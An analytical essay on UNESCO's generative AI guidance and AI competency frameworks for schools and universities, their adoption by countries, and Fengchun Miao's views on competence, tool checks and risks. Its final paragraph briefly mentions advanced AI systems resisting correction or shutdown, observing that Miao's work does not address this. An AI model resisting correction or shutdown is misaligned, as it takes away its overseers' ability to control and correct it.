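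Either way, the text is weak evidence of what Miao privately thinks. A UNESCO official drafts within the agency's existing positions, and his superiors and reviewers can change the wording. A co-author may also have insisted on a sentence or talked him out of one. The 2021 guidance carries a notice that its opinions are the authors' and not necessarily UNESCO's, but there were four authors, and the notice mainly protects the agency.

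His talks are somewhat better evidence of his own views. The Shanghai text has a note that it represents only the speaker's personal opinion, and Miao marked some of its more unusual ideas with "in my opinion". Hong Kong Polytechnic University's abstract for his 2024 talk in Hong Kong, by contrast, follows the official guidance closely, so at the very least he was willing to defend the guidance in person. Miao proposed to derive the eight controversies from eight "basic asks", which included human agency, equity, linguistic and cultural diversity, and plural opinions. He also blamed the absence of national regulation for leaving users' data unprotected and schools unprepared to check the tools.

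### Uptake and objections

The guidance has circulated widely. The catalogue lists editions in English, French, Spanish, Russian and Arabic. The ASEAN Magazine's *UNESCO Guidance for Generative AI in Education and Research* (2024) summarised it for readers in Southeast Asia, and a Canadian library lists it in Mount Saint Vincent University's *Guidance for generative AI in education and research*. None of this shows that a ministry or university has written the advice into its own rules. Even a country that adopted an age limit of 13 might have taken it from the companies' terms of use. The clearest parallel is in UNESCO's own later work. The statement that ministers adopted at Digital Learning Week in 2026 also calls for AI suited to children's age and for control over educational data.

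The guidance is weak because no government has to follow it. Miao said in Shanghai that member states "should and must" implement UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on the ethics of AI, but that recommendation is not legally binding either, and the guidance has even less standing. But UNESCO could not have produced a stronger instrument within a year of ChatGPT's release. Most schools had no AI policy, and a ministry starting from nothing could at least use the guidance as a draft.

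The other problem is how quickly the technology changes. Giannini acknowledged this at the launch, in a Reuters interview carried by Arab News' *UNESCO seeks regulation in first guidance on GenAI use in education* (2023), saying "We are struggling to align the speed of transformation of the education system" with that of the technology. The guidance lists the models then available, which was bound to go out of date, and much of its advice assumes a student typing questions into a chatbot. It gives too little attention to systems that carry out a whole assignment by themselves. Its recommendations on privacy, independent checking and teacher training depend much less on which model a school uses, and a ministry could still adopt them today with few changes.

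## The AI competency frameworks and Miao's own public views

### What schools already taught about AI

The 2021 and 2023 guidance was mostly about what governments should do. It left open what pupils and teachers should learn about AI, and UNESCO started on that question by finding out what schools already taught. Its 2022 report, *K-12 AI Curricula*, covered school AI courses that national or local governments had approved or were about to approve.

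Mahon, Mac Namee and Becker describe UNESCO's method in *Mapping Upper Secondary Computer Science Specifications Against UNESCO's Framework of AI*. UNESCO sent one questionnaire to representatives of its 193 member states and another to more than 10,000 people in companies and higher education. Its researchers also interviewed officials, developers and academics, then went through each curriculum and listed what pupils were supposed to learn.

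Only 11 countries had such curricula in use: Armenia, Austria, Belgium, China, India, South Korea, Kuwait, Portugal, Qatar, Serbia and the United Arab Emirates. Together they had 14. Germany, Jordan, Bulgaria and Saudi Arabia were preparing their first, and Serbia was preparing another. UNESCO sorted the 222 learning outcomes it found into knowledge, skills, and values and attitudes. Pupils were to program robots, build models that make predictions, protect personal data and understand that humans control AI. In the report, UNESCO described what schools did without taking a position on what they should do.

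Mahon and colleagues used the list to check computer science courses for 16- to 18-year-olds in Ireland, the four parts of the United Kingdom, Malta and Western Australia. They found large gaps in both the technical and the ethical outcomes. In six of the seven places, the course did not cover designing a machine learning process to be transparent and fair. In England the subject is also optional, so many pupils would miss even what the course does cover.

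### The two frameworks of 2024

In 2024, UNESCO moved from describing to recommending when it published two AI competency frameworks, one for teachers and one for students. Miao wrote the teachers' framework with Mutlu Cukurova of University College London, and the students' framework with Kelly Shiohira and others. Both are grids, with broad aspects of competence as rows and levels as columns. Each cell is one competency with its own learning goals.

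The teachers' framework has 15 competencies, which in plain words are:

| Aspect | Acquire | Deepen | Create |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-centred mindset | Protecting human agency | Keeping people accountable | Responsibility to society |
| Ethics of AI | Knowing the main principles | Using AI safely and responsibly | Helping to write the rules |
| AI foundations and applications | Basic knowledge of AI and its uses | Skill in applying AI | Adapting and creating tools |
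| AI pedagogy | AI-assisted teaching | Building AI into lesson design | Transforming teaching with AI |
| AI for professional development | Learning throughout a career | Learning with colleagues | Transforming the profession |

Every teacher should reach the first level. The second is for "master teachers" and the third for experts. A teacher at the first level should know, among other things, that relying too much on AI weakens people's thinking, and should have tested a few AI tools. An expert should be able to adapt a tool for a school and help write the school's rules on AI.

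The students' framework has 12 competencies, again in plain words:

| Aspect | Understand | Apply | Create |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-centred mindset | Understanding human agency | Holding people accountable | AI society citizenship |
| Ethics of AI | Taking ethical principles to heart | Using AI safely and responsibly | Building ethics into the design |
| AI techniques and applications | How AI works | Data and programming skills | Making AI tools |
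| AI system design | Defining the problem | Planning the system's structure | Testing and improving the system |

The top row is the least technical and the hardest to picture as a lesson. At the first level, pupils learn that people direct AI, that laws and institutions can control it, and that the balance between their own choices and the machine's can shift. ProFuturo's *Preparing Students and Teachers for a Future with AI* has a task that would suit a class whose mathematics program picks each pupil's next exercise, although the task is meant to illustrate the teachers' framework. The teacher makes sure pupils understand how the program reaches its recommendations and teaches them to review their mistakes by hand. Pupils could then compare their own diagnosis with the program's.

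At the second level, pupils learn that AI companies have legal obligations, and that people who use AI to make decisions about others are responsible for those decisions too. The class could discuss a case in which the program wrongly keeps a pupil on easy exercises for a month, and decide whether the company, the school or the teacher should have noticed. At the third level, pupils consider their own responsibilities as citizens of a society that uses AI. They could draft rules for the program, including when a teacher must overrule it, and defend them to the head teacher.

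In his slides for the May 2026 keynote in Hong Kong, Miao marked the second level as the one all students should reach by the time they finish. The third is for extended work and elective courses. This makes sense for building AI tools, which most people will never need to do, but less sense for citizenship, since pupils who skip the elective will still vote on AI laws and live under them. The first two levels do cover regulation and accountability, so the gap is smaller than it looks from the labels.

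The row on system design also means that pupils should learn to judge when AI should not be used at all, before they scope a problem for an AI system. *Encouraging Students' Responsible Use of GenAI in Software Engineering Education* (2025) highlights this judgement in its summary of the students' framework, and the warning against over-reliance in its summary of the teachers' framework. Both are useful even to pupils who never write code.

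### How many countries have taken them up

In Hong Kong, Miao reported that over 50 countries were developing or completing national AI competency frameworks, up from seven. The earlier figure probably comes from UNESCO's framework for teachers. According to that framework, as quoted in *UNESCO AI competence framework for teachers*, a page by the German university RPTU, only seven countries had developed AI frameworks or programmes for teachers by 2022. If so, the comparison is uneven, because the old figure covers finished work and the new one includes work in progress. The new figure may also include frameworks for students.

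UNESCO promoted the frameworks at five two-day regional seminars between April 2024 and December 2025. Miao said the seminars trained more than 1,500 policy-makers from around 130 countries. That is about 12 people per country, enough to start a national framework but far too few to train a country's teachers. Another project offers seminars and support to the G77 and China, a large group of developing countries.

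Egypt is the best-documented case of influence, with direct evidence from the ministers responsible. In October 2025 its communications and education ministries jointly endorsed a national framework for teachers at a workshop organised with UNESCO's Cairo office. According to TechAfrica News' *Egypt Endorses National AI Competency Framework for Teachers with UNESCO* (2025), the communications minister said that Egypt had adapted the framework from UNESCO's, and the education minister said that work on it began after the previous year's Digital Learning Week in Paris.

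The Egyptians changed a good deal. Their framework has four pillars: putting humans before technology, using AI ethically, mastering AI technologies, and designing AI systems for education. These look more like the four aspects of UNESCO's framework for students than the five in its framework for teachers. The communications minister named HP, Microsoft, IBM and Huawei as partners in training teachers and students. Companies can supply expertise that a ministry lacks, but they also sell the products that teachers are supposed to learn to judge.

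Miao's other examples are weaker. Cambodia had started developing its first ICT and AI framework for teachers, with UNESCO's support and international funding. He also cited Guangdong, a Chinese province that issued frameworks for students and teachers in March 2025, but gave no evidence that its officials had worked from UNESCO's text.

Countries can have their own reasons for writing an AI competency framework. In Lebanon, the Center for Educational Research and Development (CRDP, 2025) presented its framework for students and teachers as part of a national curriculum reform. Counting national frameworks therefore overstates UNESCO's influence unless someone checks each one for borrowing from UNESCO's.

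China's national framework for school pupils, released on 30 November 2026, illustrates the difficulty. It has 12 indicators in four areas, with requirements for three stages of schooling, and UNESCO's has 12 competencies in four aspects at three levels. But the Chinese areas cover values, knowledge, skills and thinking, and the stages are based on pupils' age rather than mastery. Global Times' *China's Ministry of Education releases AI literacy framework* (2026) mentions neither UNESCO nor Miao. An official presented the framework as tailored to China's conditions and as a Chinese contribution to AI education worldwide. The matching numbers may well be a coincidence.

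### The draft for higher education

Miao also presented draft frameworks for university teachers and students in the Hong Kong talk. The teacher draft keeps the five aspects of the school version and adds a sixth, AI for research, which runs from finding ideas through data analysis to making discoveries. The student draft keeps four aspects but aims each level at a different group: first all students, then safe and fluent users of the AI tools in their own field, and finally people who can help create such tools.

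Before drafting, UNESCO asked 1,178 higher education teachers in 68 countries to evaluate 18 competencies, the 15 from the school framework and three on research. The percentages are presumably the share who considered each competency relevant:

| Aspect | Acquire | Deepen | Create |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-centred mindset | 92% | 94.2% | 95.4% |
| Ethics of AI | 97% | 97% | 95.6% |
| AI foundations and applications | 93.6% | 94% | 87.5% |
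| AI pedagogy | 88.5% | 86.7% | 86.4% |
| AI for research | 85.2% / 88.2% | 85.4% / 87.4% | 82.4% / 85.2% |
| AI for professional development | 85.3% | 84.7% | 80.1% |

Miao gave two figures for each research competency without explaining the difference. Support was strongest for ethics and weakest for using AI to transform one's own profession. Teachers also supported principles somewhat more than teaching with AI. They may have doubts about the tools, or may just be reluctant to vote against ethics.

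Everything in the survey received at least 80% support, so the results were little help in deciding what to leave out. An average of about 17 teachers responded per country, too few to show much about any one country, and people who answer a UNESCO survey on AI are probably more interested in the subject than their colleagues. The draft changed the name of the least popular competency from "AI for professional transformation" to "cross-phase professional diagnostics", which is harder to understand.

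### Whether anyone learns from them

People can approve of a competency without having acquired it. A lecturer can agree that colleagues should use AI safely and still paste students' personal data into a chatbot. Testing whether teachers have a competency would require setting them a task and marking what they do.

UNESCO does want assessments of this kind. Miao's slides contain a template that starts from each competency, sets learning objectives to suit teachers' backgrounds, and leads to test items and grades. The column for grading criteria is still marked "to be defined". Leaving the criteria to each country is reasonable, since a village school and a technical college need different tests, but two countries could then report the same level of competence and mean quite different things by it.

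Independent writers have mostly used the frameworks as checklists. Bai (2025) summarised the teachers' version in a journal article, *Overview and summary of AI competency framework for teachers*. The University of Southampton's *Where do I start?* asks staff to rate themselves from 1 to 5 on each point. This is a sensible way to start thinking about the subject but a poor measure of skill, because beginners often don't know what they are missing. The Raspberry Pi Foundation's *Exploring how well Experience AI maps to UNESCO's AI competency framework* compared the objectives of lessons developed with Google DeepMind to UNESCO's goals for students and found that they did not match one to one. None of these publications measured what teachers or pupils had learned.

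A more basic criticism appears in *Rethinking Generative AI Literacy* (2026), which proposes a teacher-training framework meant to complement UNESCO's. It argues that Miao and Cukurova specify what teachers should be able to do without explaining how they learn to do it. It also argues that they don't explain what makes a particular use of generative AI deepen learning or replace it. This second gap is real, although anyone proposing an additional framework has an interest in finding gaps in the existing ones. A teacher who has reached "AI-assisted teaching" still has to decide whether a chatbot's hints will help students think or do the thinking for them. The grid has a place for that decision, but the research needed to make it hardly exists yet.

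If Egypt's ministry trains teachers in stages, researchers could properly test the training by comparing the first groups' lessons and their pupils' work with those of similar teachers still waiting for it. Without such a comparison, the figure of over 50 countries is evidence only of interest.

### Miao's case for competence first

Miao was blunter in his Hong Kong slides than in UNESCO's publications. The slides are terse and omit anything he added aloud, but they are the clearest recent statement of his position. He wrote that AI is "far from a sufficient maturity" and gave four reasons: there are no safe general models to build on, too few specialised tools for education, too few skilled users and people to support them, and no social agreement on how to use AI.

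These objections do not depend on AI lacking ability, so the rapid progress of the models does not refute Miao. A system that solves hard mathematics problems can still be unsuitable for a ten-year-old to use unsupervised. His argument is weaker because he set no threshold. A minister who accepted it would not know which tools are safe enough, or how many trained teachers a school needs before it may start using them.

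His statement that "administrative or commercial hype without AI competency is anti-educational" follows from this. He argued that the benefits of AI in education spill over from people's competence, so a ministry that buys software before building competence has the order wrong. This is plausible, because someone who cannot spot a chatbot's mistakes will learn them. But people also learn to use tools by using them, and strictly requiring competence first would delay the practice that builds it. His own framework is more flexible than his statement, since it has teachers try out tools at the first level.

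He also wrote, without citing a study, that education's role in building AI competence, and its long-term impact, "have been verified". This is surprisingly confident, given that he had written two years earlier that there was very little robust evidence of AI's benefits in education. The two claims are compatible, since teaching about AI is different from teaching with it, but both need evidence.

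Miao may have been thinking of China. He traced its AI-related school courses back to 2004 and cited an estimate that the country produced 47% of the world's leading AI researchers in 2022. School courses may have helped, but the slides do not separate their effect from the effects of the country's size, universities and pay.

For students, Miao worries mainly that AI will weaken their agency, intellectual development and creativity. For teachers, he worries about both agency and rights, because a school may use AI to reduce their role or hold them responsible for a system they did not choose. He insisted that trained teachers are necessary but not sufficient for using AI well, and that schools should not blame teachers when the other conditions are missing. Many teachers are overloaded, and many schools have equipment too old to run AI.

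Shafika Isaacs, now head of the Paris section, holds similar views. UN News interviewed her for *'We need to dismantle the myths' surrounding AI in education* (2026), which reported UNESCO's position that predictions that AI will largely replace teachers are overstated. UNESCO estimates that the world will need another 44 million teachers by 2030. Miao's defence of teachers is thus also UNESCO policy.

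### Checking the tools, and China's rules

Miao wants governments to check AI tools before schools use them. His criteria include security, bias, accuracy, suitability for different ages and abilities, and whether the training data represent the languages and cultures of the tool's users. He also wants inspectors to examine the company's business model and the effect on teachers' rights. In a 2024 text with a UNESCO colleague, he put regulation first, then fair access, then guidance on proper use.

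An update can change how a product behaves after it has passed such a check, so inspectors would have to repeat the check. Small countries could hardly afford this alone. They might share the work, but they would still need local people for the criteria on language and culture. Miao pointed to an early attempt in Beijing called PolarisEDU, a test environment for educational language models. It is apparently connected with his own university, Beijing Normal.

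He considers China's existing rules incomplete on this point. His slides list the country's laws on data security and personal information, its rules on deepfakes and generative AI, and, most recently, the measures on labelling AI-generated content that the internet regulator published in March 2025. Since September 2025, companies have had to give such content a visible label and another in the file's metadata. Below the list, Miao wrote that China still needs a way to validate AI for education. Labelling does not meet that need, because a teacher who sees from a label that AI generated a worksheet still has to check whether the answers are correct.

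### Which risks Miao discusses

Most of the dangers Miao describes already exist in some form, including over-reliance, biased or false output, the misuse of pupils' data, deepfakes, and companies that use AI to manipulate people's emotions. He also worries about culture, and has used the phrase "AI-driven colonization" and called on countries to reclaim their "intellectual sovereignty". This is a stronger version of the concern in the 2023 guidance that models reproduce the values of richer countries. The 2024 text adds AI's energy consumption and electronic waste.

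"Human control over AI" is one of the goals for students, and by this Miao means control through laws and institutions. He contrasted "human-centralism" with "machine centrism" and used Plato's cave, in which prisoners take shadows for reality, to ask what sort of competence could free people from AI. Both concern dependence and judgement. Neither the slides nor the 2024 text discusses advanced AI systems that resist human attempts to correct them or switch them off. The closest he comes is a goal at the highest level of the students' framework, where pupils learn the skills and responsibilities involved in improving, reconfiguring or shutting down an AI system. This goal assumes that the system won't prevent them from doing so.
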